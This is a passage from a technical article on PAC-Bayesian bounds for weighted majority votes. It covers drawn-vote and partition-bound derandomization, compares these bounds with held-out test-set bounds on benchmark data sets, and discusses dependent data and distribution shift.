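kl( L̂(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ ( ln(ρ_S(h)/π(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

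For the 100 stumps with a uniform prior, suppose ρ_S puts half the weight on the best stump and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The log-ratio is ln 50, or 3.91, if we draw the best stump. It is −0.68 if we draw any other, because that stump is less likely under the posterior than under the prior. The average over draws from ρ_S is 1.61, which is the divergence KL(ρ_S‖π).

The probability 1 − δ is now over the draws of both the sample and the rule. On some samples, the bound may be false for a large share of the possible rule draws. With δ = 0.05, Markov's inequality implies that the bound fails for half or more of the rule draws on at most 10% of samples.

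Users can tune the training procedure on the sample, since the theorem treats the whole procedure as one algorithm. But they can't draw ten rules and keep the one with the lowest bound, because the rule they keep no longer has the distribution ρ_S. Choosing among ten draws requires a failure probability of δ/10 for each, which adds ln 10 to the numerator.

### One drawn vote

Bastian and colleagues apply the theorem to sets of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and one draw of ρ from the learned posterior Q,

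kl( L̂_V(ρ) ‖ L_V(ρ) ) ≤ ( ln(Q(ρ)/Q₀(ρ)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where Q(ρ) and Q₀(ρ) are now probability densities. The bound certifies the deterministic vote with the drawn weights. It doesn't certify the vote with the mean weights, or the stochastic vote that keeps drawing new ones.

For Dirichlet distributions with parameters α(h) in the posterior and β(h) in the prior, the log-ratio is

ln( B(β)/B(α) ) + sum over h of (α(h) − β(h)) ln ρ(h),

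where B is the constant that makes each density integrate to 1. The log-ratio depends on the draw. With posterior parameters of 50, 30 and 20 and a uniform prior, it is 3.8 for the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 2.1 for the less typical weights 0.58, 0.22 and 0.20. On average it is 2.85, the divergence that the stochastic vote pays.

A penalty that changes with each draw makes training harder. Bastian and colleagues therefore also adapt a 2024 theorem by Viallard and co-authors, which uses the Rényi divergence between the whole distributions. For a number λ > 1 fixed in advance, this divergence is

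D_λ(Q‖Q₀) = (1/(λ − 1)) ln E_{Q₀}[ (Q/Q₀)^λ ],

and the bound becomes

kl( L̂_V(ρ) ‖ L_V(ρ) ) ≤ ( D_λ(Q‖Q₀) + ((2λ − 1)/(λ − 1)) ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n) ) / n.

The right-hand side is the same for every draw, but the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL(Q‖Q₀), and the confidence term is much larger than in the density-ratio bound. With λ = 1.5, the value Bastian and colleagues use, the term is 4 ln(2/δ), or 14.8 for δ = 0.05, compared with 3.0 in the density-ratio bound. The term grows without limit as λ approaches 1, but raising λ increases the divergence.

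The table compares the bounds for the three voters with 2,000 examples, assuming each has a training error of 0.20. For the stochastic vote, the training error is the average over draws.

| Certified predictor | Divergence or log-ratio | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic vote, new weights for each prediction | 2.85 | 0.243 |
| One drawn vote, density ratio (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 3.82 | 0.245 |
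| One drawn vote, Rényi divergence with λ = 1.5 | 3.03 | 0.264 |

Certifying one drawn vote instead of the stochastic vote loosens the bound very little here, and most of the extra looseness of the Rényi version comes from its confidence term.

The Rényi version also restricts the posterior. For Dirichlet distributions, D_λ is finite only if every α(h) exceeds β(h)(λ − 1)/λ. With λ = 1.5 and a uniform prior, every α(h) must stay above 1/3, which limits how far training can reduce a voter's weight.

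During training, the algorithm draws a set of weights for each small batch of examples, calculates the bound and adjusts the Dirichlet parameters. After training, it draws the final weights. Each step takes little compute because the algorithm never averages over all possible votes.

When the voters come from the same sample, Bastian and colleagues cross-test two halves, drawing one vote for each half and bounding a weighted average of the two votes' expected losses. With equal weights, this average is the error rate of a predictor that picks one of the two votes by a fair coin toss. A user who wants only one of them has to double the bound, since one vote could account for all the errors. Combining the two into a single vote with equal weights doesn't avoid this, because the combined vote can err whenever either of them does. The method therefore doesn't completely remove the random choice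 and the factor of two in this setting.

### An identity for any chosen vote

Leblanc and Germain bound the error of a vote that the user chooses, without a random draw. They start from an identity that holds for any rule h and any distribution Q over rules. Write L(Q) for the average expected loss under Q. On each example, some share of Q is wrong. Let a be the average of this share over the new examples that h gets right, and b the average over those that h gets wrong. Then

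L(Q) = b L(h) + a (1 − L(h)).

Solving for L(h) gives

L(h) = ( L(Q) − a ) / ( b − a ),

as long as a and b differ. For a weighted vote, we take Q to be the weights ρ themselves, so that L(Q) is the average loss of the voters and the wrong share on an example is the error weight W. Since the vote errs when W is at least 1/2, b is at least 1/2 and a is below 1/2. Setting a = 0 and b = 1/2 gives the factor-two bound.

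The right-hand side falls when a or b rises, provided that L(Q) is below b, so higher lower limits on a and b give a better bound. We also need an upper limit on L(Q). We can estimate a and b from the sample if the vote was chosen in advance. Leblanc and Germain prove a version of the kl form for these estimates, in which the sample size for b is the number of examples that the vote gets wrong. A vote with a training error of 5% on 2,000 examples would leave only 100 for estimating b. More importantly, estimating a and b this way isn't valid for a vote whose weights depend on the sample, because the weights also determine which examples enter each average.

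Leblanc and Germain therefore look for lower bounds that hold with certainty for every set of weights. The bound on a is usually zero, while the weights give a bound on b that can be higher than 1/2.

### The most even split of the weights

On any example, the voters form two groups, those that are right and those that are wrong. When the vote errs, the wrong group has at least half the weight, so W can't be smaller than the smallest group total that reaches one half. To find this total, divide the voters into two groups with totals as close as possible and take the larger total, s. Then b ≥ s, and

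L_V(ρ) ≤ E_ρ L / s.

This is the partition bound, in which 1/s replaces the factor of two. We still need an upper limit on E_ρ L, which any PAC-Bayesian bound can supply. The inequality b ≥ s depends only on the weights, so it adds nothing to the failure probability, and the result holds for the deterministic vote under all weights at once.

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the most even split is the first voter against the other two, with totals of 0.6 and 0.4. Whenever the vote errs, the wrong side therefore has at least 0.6 of the weight, so the factor is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

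| Weights | Larger total in the most even split | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Three equal weights | 0.667 | 1.50 |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 101 equal weights | 0.505 | 1.98 |
| 100 equal weights | 0.5 | 2.00 |

Finding the most even split is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Leblanc and Germain use an integer-programming solver, which they find practical for the votes in their experiments.

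The factor is usually close to 2 when there are many voters with differing weights. Twenty voters can be split into two groups in more than 500,000 ways, and one of these splits typically divides the weight almost evenly. The factor stays well below 2 only if one voter has clearly more than half the weight or if only a few voters have substantial weight.

### Why the partition bound suits votes with few effective voters

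Leblanc and Germain use this pattern. They first choose weights that minimize the bound on L(Q). Next, they set the smallest weights to zero as long as this lowers the partition bound, and then move weight from the smallest to the largest. These changes concentrate the vote on fewer voters, so errors have fewer chances to cancel.

When one voter has more than half the weight, the vote always agrees with that voter, so there is no cancellation. Two rows in the table are like this, the one with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the one with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We could then bound the dominant voter's error directly. Suppose the best of the 100 stumps has a weight of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. With λ fixed at 349, the bound on the average loss is 0.246, and dividing by 0.9 gives a partition bound of 0.274. The vote makes the same predictions as the best stump, and putting all the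 weight on that stump gives an ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound of 0.244.

With three equal weights, the vote can correct any single voter's mistake. Even so, the partition bound in this form can't prove that a vote is more accurate than its best voter. Since s is at most 1, E_ρ L/s is never below the voters' average loss, which is never below the loss of the best one. The factor-two bound has the same limitation, but the tandem bound and the C-bound do not.

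We can remove this limitation by taking Q to be a distribution over votes. Leblanc and Germain do this with a Dirichlet distribution and certify the deterministic vote with the mean weights. L(Q) is then the average loss of the drawn votes, which can be far below that of the voters. When the vote with the mean weights errs, the wrong voters have parameters that add up to at least sK, so a drawn vote errs with probability at least

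I( (1 − s)K, sK ).

The factor is 1 divided by this number. For the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1.34 when K = 10 and 1.02 when K = 100, compared with 1.67 for drawn voters. A larger K lowers the factor but raises the divergence. For 100 equal weights, the factor is 2 for every K. For the 101 independent voters with every parameter equal to 1, the factor is 1.85, which lowers the bound on the vote with equal weights from 0.016 to 0.015.

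Leblanc and Germain also use normal distributions with a variance of 1 for the weights, which gives a positive lower limit on a for two labels. Even when every voter is right, random noise in the weights can make a drawn vote err. With 100 mean weights of 0.1 each, this happens with probability 0.159, so a is at least 0.159. If the average loss of the drawn votes is 0.25, the vote with the mean weights has an error rate of at most

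(0.25 − 0.159) / (0.5 − 0.159) = 0.27,

where doubling would give 0.50. The disadvantage is that the same noise keeps the average loss of the drawn votes above 0.159 even if the vote with the mean weights is perfect.

The identity can also give lower limits on a vote's error rate, which Leblanc and Germain suggest could help measure fairness. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, W is at most 0.1 when the vote is right, so a is at most 0.1, and b is at most 1. If the average loss is 0.25, the vote's error rate is therefore between 0.17 and 0.28. In practice, the average loss would also need upper and lower limits from the sample.

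### A route through smooth losses

In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) prove a generalization bound for the deterministic predictor whose parameters are the mean of a posterior. Replacing random parameters with their mean changes the loss both on the sample and on new data, and the generalization gap changes by exactly the difference between the two. They show that this difference shrinks as the sample grows if the loss is smooth, so the bound needs neither a factor of two nor a random draw.

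The paper doesn't apply the method to votes, but its result for linear predictors can cover a binary vote over fixed voters, because such a vote outputs the sign of a weighted sum of predictions. The zero-one loss isn't smooth, so we would have to replace it with a smooth loss that is at least 1 whenever the vote errs. Correct predictions with small margins would then also add to the training loss, much as they do in a margin bound. If each of the M voters predicts +1 or −1, the squared length of the vector of predictions is M, which multiplies two of the penalty terms. We can offset this with a narrower posterior, but that raises the divergence.

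## How loose the bounds are in practice

The factor-two bound on the vote over the 100 stumps is 0.59, although the stumps' average training error is only 0.25. This is for equal weights, n = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and the square-root form of the PAC-Bayesian bound. The difference builds up as follows:

| Step | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average training error | | 0.250 |
| Sampling error for one predictor fixed in advance | 0.027 | 0.277 |
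| Extra term ln(2√n) in the square-root form | 0.016 | 0.293 |
| Divergence from the prior | 0 | 0.293 |
| Doubling | 0.293 | 0.587 |

The last two rows before the doubling show how much choosing the weights after seeing the sample adds to the bound. The divergence is zero here because the weights equal the prior. With equal weights on only ten stumps, the divergence would add another 0.006. The union bound also gives 0.587.

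Doubling causes 87% of the increase, mostly because it doubles the training error. More data would therefore help little, since the bound would still be 0.505 with a million examples and the same training error. Sharper inequalities don't help much either. The kl form gives about 0.58, and fixing λ at 349 gives 0.561. Even a teacher who commits to equal weights in advance, and so avoids any penalty for selecting them, gets a bound of 0.555.

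Whether a bound of 0.59 is loose depends on the vote's actual error rate, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50 when the average loss is 0.25. Measuring the looseness therefore requires a separate estimate of the error rate, usually from held-out examples.

### Testing the vote on held-out examples

Suppose the teacher sets aside 400 of the 2,000 examples and chooses the weights on the other 1,600. The finished vote doesn't depend on the 400 examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, with a slack of 0.061. This bound doesn't require a prior, a divergence term or doubling.

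If the vote makes 60 mistakes on the 400 examples (an invented figure), its error rate is at most 0.211, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the test set. The kl version lowers this to 0.197. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.183, the error rate at which 60 or fewer mistakes would have a probability of 5%.

This leaves the teacher only 1,600 of the 2,000 examples for training. The guarantee also covers only the vote chosen on those 1,600, so it no longer holds if the teacher retrains on all 2,000. Strictly, a test set can be used only once. Frey and colleagues point out that anyone who adjusts an algorithm in response to its test results needs a new, independent test set.

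Several votes can share a test set if the teacher fixes them all before looking at any results. A union bound raises the slack from 0.061 to 0.081 for ten votes and to 0.097 for 100. But if each new vote depends on earlier results, the union bound has to cover every vote the teacher might have built in response to any result, and the teacher rarely knows how many there are.

A bound calculated on the whole sample can still be lower than a test-set bound if it applies to the vote without doubling. Take two kl bounds for the same observed error rate, a PAC-Bayesian one from all n examples and one from a test set of m examples. The PAC-Bayesian bound is lower when

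divergence + ln(2√n/δ) < (n/m) ln(1/δ).

With n = 2,000 training examples and m = 400 test examples, the PAC-Bayesian bound is smaller than the test-set bound at the same error rate only if the divergence is below 7.5. The stochastic vote over three voters has a divergence of 2.85 and a training error of 0.20, so its PAC-Bayesian bound is 0.243, compared with 0.252 from 400 test examples at the same error rate. For 101 voters with every Dirichlet parameter raised from 1 to 10, the divergence is 77. In that case, if the training and test errors are both zero, the PAC-Bayesian bound is 0.041 and the test-set bound is 0.007.

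### Samples of about 30 examples

Holding out data for testing hurts most when data is scarce. In 2021 Andrew Foong and co-authors asked how tight PAC-Bayesian and test-set bounds can be with around 30 examples. They considered all the bounds that follow from the general theorem of Germain and colleagues, which lets the user choose the function f in the proof.

"How Tight Can PAC-Bayes Be in the Small Data Regime?" proves a limit on how low a PAC-Bayesian bound can be on average. When the posterior equals the prior, this limit is the Chernoff test-set bound, which is the kl bound for one fixed rule. The paper also studies artificial classification problems with one input variable, where both the prior and the form of the bound can be tuned numerically. In these problems, the PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with Chernoff test-set bounds, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better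 guarantees.

To see why, suppose there are 30 examples, the observed error rate is 0.20, and δ = 0.05. The PAC-Bayesian rows use all 30 examples and assume a divergence of zero, while the test-set rows use 15.

| Bound | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayesian, kl form | 0.49 |
| PAC-Bayesian, without the term ln(2√n) | 0.41 |
| Test set, Chernoff | 0.51 |
| Test set, exact binomial | 0.44 |

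On average, the proof can't give a bound lower than the ideal one in the second row. Even this ideal bound is higher than the exact test-set bound once the divergence exceeds 0.83, and choosing one of three equally likely voters already gives a divergence of 1.10. The comparison favours the test set in one respect, because a rule trained on 15 examples will usually have a higher error rate than one trained on 30.

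In 2024 Fredrik Hellström and Benjamin Guedj identified the best function f for this kind of proof and confirmed that the known bounds for losses between 0 and 1 are already close to optimal. A different f is therefore unlikely to tighten those bounds much.

### Six bounds on 12 data sets

Leblanc and Germain compared six bounds on real data, with five random seeds per data set. On seven data sets with two labels, the voters were decision stumps fixed in advance, ten per input feature. On five data sets with more than two labels, the voters were the 200 trees of a random forest, cross-tested on two halves of the data.

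Five of the methods chose the weights by minimizing their own bound. The exception was the VC method, which minimized an ordinary training loss and needed a validation set to tune its settings. For forests, it also used half of the data to train the trees and the other half to choose the weights. Depending on the method, the posterior could be a distribution over single voters, or a Dirichlet or normal distribution over votes. Leblanc and Germain report whichever gave the lowest bound. (Picking among three options should add up to ln 3 to the numerator of the bound, which is a small amount on most of these data sets.)

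Each cell gives the bound and then the test error, in percent:

| Method | Adult | Mushroom | MNIST | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-two | 46.9 / 22.2 | 12.2 / 4.8 | 26.9 / 8.0 | 84.9 / 34.9 |
| Tandem | 52.9 / 15.8 | 20.6 / 0.5 | 44.7 / 4.4 | 138.3 / 36.6 |
| Binomial | 51.4 / 24.1 | 12.6 / 1.1 | 35.8 / 4.3 | 120.1 / 55.0 |
| C-bound | 74.5 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 4.8 | – | – |
| VC | 78.9 / 17.2 | 59.1 / 4.8 | 37.4 / 15.8 | 73.4 / 39.7 |
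| Partition | 23.2 / 21.7 | 6.1 / 4.8 | 23.6 / 22.6 | 55.8 / 53.8 |

The partition bound was the lowest on all 12 data sets, often by a wide margin. But on MNIST, the vote with the lowest bound was also the least accurate. The binomial method's vote had a test error of 4.3% and a bound of 35.8%. The partition method's bound, 23.6%, was close to its vote's test error because that error was much higher, at 22.6%.

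The VC bound gets looser with more voters. Adult has about 1,200 stumps, so the slack would be 0.43 even if all 32,561 examples in the data set were used to compute the bound. Yet the VC bound was lower than the factor-two bound on three data sets, including Protein, where there were fewer voters and the factor of two added more to the bound.

The results for each type of distribution allow a fairer comparison. On MNIST, the partition method with a Dirichlet distribution had the same test error as the binomial vote, 4.3%, and its bound was 31.3%, which is 4.5 points lower. On Fashion-MNIST, both had a test error of 13.0%, with a bound of 44.8% for the partition method and 49.9% for the binomial vote. These improvements at equal accuracy are far smaller than a factor of two. The largest clear gain was on Sensorless, a data set about the condition of motors, where the partition method had a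 bound of 1.4% and a test error of 0.4%. The next best bound was 15.3%, for a vote with a test error of 3.0%.

### When the vote is really one voter

On several data sets, the partition bound is almost exactly half the factor-two bound. It is 6.1% versus 12.2% on Mushroom, 8.7% versus 17.4% on Svmguide1, and 37.8% versus 75.2% on Haberman. The two votes have the same average test error on each of these data sets.

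Leblanc and Germain don't report the weights, but we can infer how uneven they are by comparing two bounds. For distributions over single voters, the factor-two bound doubles an upper limit on the voters' average loss. The partition bound divides such a limit by s, where s is the larger group's total when the weights are split as evenly as possible into two groups. If the partition bound is half the factor-two bound, s must be close to 1.

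That is possible only if one voter has nearly all the weight. When no voter has more than half, we can split the voters into two sides that each have at most two thirds of the weight. If some voter has at least a third, we put it alone on one side. Otherwise, we add voters to one side until their total reaches a third, and the total stays below two thirds because each voter adds less than a third. So whenever s is above two thirds, a single voter has weight s and decides every vote.

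The argument assumes that the two methods had similar bounds on the average loss. This is reasonable because the factor-two method sets its weights to minimize that bound. If the partition method's bound was no lower, s was at least 0.99 on all three data sets, apart from rounding and differences between seeds.

Results from Bastian and colleagues support the same reading for three more data sets. Leblanc and Germain's factor-two figures for these data sets come from normal distributions over votes, so they don't allow a direct comparison. Bastian and colleagues minimized the factor-two bound over single voters:

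| Data set | Half the factor-two bound (%) | Partition bound (%) | Test error, factor-two (%) | Test error, partition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodRNA | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 23.6 |
| MNIST | 23.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.6 | 26.6 | 25.3 | 25.4 |

A test error of about 22% on MNIST is typical of a single tree rather than a forest. The forest bound of 23.6% suggests that the factor applies separately to the vote from each half of the data, and that the certificate covers the average error of the two votes. If the final vote instead combined one tree from each half with equal weights, s would be one half and the bound would be about 47%.

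The collapse seems to happen while the method minimizes the bound on the average loss, as in the 2020 experiment with random forests. Leblanc and Germain also found that concentrating the weights further after training lowered the bound on some data sets but barely changed the test error.

When a vote has collapsed to one voter, the partition bound is an ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound on that voter. It is then lower than the factor-two bound only because the factor-two bound unnecessarily doubles that voter's error rate. This doesn't explain the result on Adult, where the low bound of 23.2% came from a Dirichlet distribution. With a distribution over single voters, the partition bound on Adult was 46.4%, barely below the factor-two bound.

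### Bounds that apply to whole votes

Bastian and colleagues tested the methods that place a distribution over whole votes on 15 data sets. They trained on 80% of the examples, tested on the other 20%, set δ = 0.05 and repeated each experiment ten times. As in Leblanc and Germain's experiments, the voters were fixed stumps for two labels and cross-tested forests for more. The cells again give the bound and the test error, in percent:

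| Method | Adult | Mushroom | MNIST | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-two | 46.9 / 22.1 | 12.3 / 4.6 | 47.2 / 22.4 | 112.6 / 54.4 |
| Tandem | 53.3 / 17.0 | 21.0 / 4.6 | 44.8 / 14.3 | 138.6 / 63.5 |
| Binomial | 41.0 / 16.2 | 11.4 / 1.1 | 30.8 / 14.5 | 127.3 / 59.3 |
| Stochastic vote, exact formula | 24.8 / 22.3 | 4.7 / 1.3 | 15.9 / 14.9 | 59.0 / 54.8 |
| One drawn vote, density ratio | 26.8 / 24.1 | 6.0 / 1.9 | 16.0 / 14.8 | 59.2 / 55.4 |
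| One drawn vote, Rényi divergence | 27.3 / 24.1 | 6.6 / 2.0 | 16.6 / 14.8 | 60.3 / 55.0 |

The direct methods gave lower bounds than the factor-two, tandem and binomial methods on all 15 data sets. On Protein, the direct bounds were about 60%, while the other three methods' bounds were above 100%. On MNIST, the direct bounds were within two percentage points of the test error.

Drawing one vote and keeping it loosened the bound only slightly on large data sets. On MNIST, the density-ratio bound was only 0.1 points above the bound for the stochastic vote. On Haberman, which has 306 examples, it was 51.5%, compared with 42.2% for the stochastic vote. Training was faster with a single drawn vote on most data sets. On MNIST, it took about 2,300 seconds with the density ratio and 5,000 with the exact formula.

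Test errors range across methods from 12.4% to 23.5% on CodRNA, and from 7.1% to 22.3% on Splice, a data set of DNA sequences. Bastian and colleagues describe the test errors as comparable across methods, which is fair for some data sets but not for these two.

On Adult, both drawn votes had a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs. About 24% of the people in this data set earn more than $50,000 a year, so a rule that always answers "no" would have this error rate. The drawn votes had probably become that constant rule, possibly because moving the weights of about 1,200 stumps away from the prior adds a large penalty to the bound under a Dirichlet distribution. If so, their bounds of about 27% certify little more than how common each label is. The binomial method had a looser bound of 41.0%, but it found a vote that was wrong only 16.2% of the time. In Leblanc and Germain's experiments, by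 contrast, the binomial method had an error of 24.1% on Adult with no variation between seeds.

Splice is the only data set on which the drawn vote had a smaller bound than the stochastic vote, at 29.3% against 32.1%. But the stochastic vote's bound had a standard deviation of 22.7 points. One failed run out of ten would produce this mean and standard deviation if the other nine bounds were near 25% and the failed run's was near 97%. The drawn vote's advantage is therefore probably due to chance in training.

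The two papers also report different test errors for some forests. On MNIST, the tandem bound is almost the same in both, at 44.7% and 44.8%, but the test errors are 4.4% and 14.3%. Neither paper explains the difference, so it is safer to compare methods within one paper.

### What the test sets could have certified

The 20% of examples that Bastian and colleagues set aside can also give a bound. The table compares the bound that each method minimized with the kl bound for one fixed rule, calculated from their average test errors with δ = 0.05. All bounds are in percent.

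| Data set | Test examples | Binomial: own bound | Binomial: test-set bound | Drawn vote: own bound | Drawn vote: test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 61 | 80.4 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 41.8 |
| Mushroom | 1,625 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 6,512 | 41.0 | 17.3 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| MNIST | 14,000 | 30.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Protein | 4,877 | 127.3 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 57.2 |

The test set gives the smaller bound in every row, even on Haberman, which has only 61 test examples. It also gives the smaller bound on all 15 data sets for the vote drawn with the density ratio. On MNIST, however, the difference is only half a point, so the direct bound is almost as tight for the drawn vote and needs no held-out data.

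A user who relied on the PAC-Bayesian bound could have trained on the held-out examples too. On MNIST, this would add 14,000 examples to the 56,000 used for training, and the bound could fall by at most about one percentage point unless the vote became more accurate. Using all the data may help training more when the sample is small. But the divergence also adds most to the bound on small samples, and on Haberman the PAC-Bayesian bound is no tighter than the held-out bound.

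Another attraction of using all the data is that the bound can replace a validation set. Leblanc and Germain's PAC-Bayesian methods needed none, but their MNIST results show the risk. Choosing the distribution with the lowest partition bound selected a vote with a test error of 22.6% over one with 4.3%. A validation set of 1,000 examples would have been more than enough to tell them apart.

### Loose bounds as training objectives

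A bound that is too loose to serve as a certificate can still be a good guide for choosing weights, because training only needs the bound to rank votes in roughly the right order. For example, adding a positive constant to a bound makes it looser without changing which weights minimize it.

Minimizing a looser bound can produce a more accurate vote. In Leblanc and Germain's experiments, the tandem bound was higher than the factor-two bound on all 12 data sets. Yet the vote that minimized the tandem bound had a lower test error than the factor-two vote on ten of them, the same error on one, and a higher error only on Protein. In Bastian and colleagues' experiments, the tandem bound was higher than the factor-two bound on 12 of 15 data sets, and its vote was more accurate on ten and less accurate on two.

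In Bastian and colleagues' experiments, the binomial bound was higher than the density-ratio bound for a drawn vote on all 15 data sets. But minimizing the binomial bound produced the more accurate vote on 13 of them, with one tie and one loss, on Protein. Many of the differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, though those on Adult and Splice are not.

The tandem and binomial bounds, unlike the factor-two bound, are also lower when the voters' errors cancel, so these comparisons don't show that looseness itself is useful.

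The bound minimized in training can differ from the one used to certify the result. Biggs and colleagues, for example, applied their margin bound to votes produced by other methods. With enough data, a user can minimize the tandem or binomial bound on most of the examples and certify the resulting vote on the rest. On MNIST, this would have reduced the binomial vote's certificate from 30.8% to 15.2%.

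### Dependent examples

All of these bounds, including the test-set bounds, assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. If they are not, the value of n in the formulas is wrong.

Suppose the teacher's 2,000 records come from 400 students, each appearing five times with the same grade and result. The training error of a rule is then an average over 400 independent draws. For one fixed stump with an expected loss of 0.25, the training error falls more than 0.027 below the expected loss on about 10% of samples, twice the 5% that the teacher allowed. With 2,000 independent students, this would happen on about 0.2% of samples.

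With the correct n, the slack of the square-root form for equal weights is 0.091 instead of 0.043, and the factor-two bound on the vote rises from 0.59 to 0.68. If the teacher kept using n = 2,000, a sharper inequality would make the problem worse by removing the safety margin that sometimes hides the mistake.

A random test set doesn't solve the problem. If the teacher holds out 400 of the 2,000 records at random, more than 99% of the held-out records have a copy among the training records, so a rule that memorizes students would look almost perfect. The teacher has to split the data by student, so that each student's five copies are all in the training set or all in the test set.

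Dependence is usually less obvious. Students in the same class share a teacher and may do well or badly together. If the 2,000 students come from 100 classes of 20, and the classes are independent draws from one source, each class's average loss can serve as a single observation. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with n = 100, and the slack for one fixed rule is 0.122 instead of 0.027. This bound holds however strongly the losses within a class depend on one another, but it is looser than necessary if they are nearly independent.

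Some PAC-Bayesian bounds allow dependence between examples. Frey and colleagues point to a 2018 bound by Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj for dependent observations, and to 2022 work by Maxime Haddouche and Guedj on data that arrive in sequence. These results replace independence with other assumptions about how the examples arise, which the user still has to justify.

### A changed data source

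Let P be last year's data source and Q this year's. A bound from last year's sample limits the vote's error rate under P. To say anything about Q, we need to know how far apart the two sources are. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Since "the vote errs" is such an event,

error rate under Q ≤ error rate under P + total variation distance.

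Suppose 2% of last year's students had changed schools during the year, and the vote was wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, so its error rate was 0.02. If 20% of this year's students have changed schools, and nothing else is different, the error rate is 0.20. The total variation distance between the two years is 0.18, which equals the increase in the error rate, so the inequality is exact here. With unlimited data from last year, the teacher could have known the 0.02 exactly and still underestimated this year's error rate by a factor of ten.

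Last year's sample contains no information about this distance. Before the exam, the teacher can use this year's homework grades to check whether the inputs have changed, but not whether the exam has become harder, because then the same grades lead to different results. Detecting that requires new labels, which here are results from this year's exam. A random sample of 100 of these results would give a Hoeffding slack of 0.122, far more than the 0.027 from 2,000 of last year's students, but the resulting bound would apply to this year's exam.

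The experiments above can't detect either problem. Bastian and colleagues, for instance, drew their test and training examples from the same data sets, so a change in the source after the data were collected would not change any figure in the tables.
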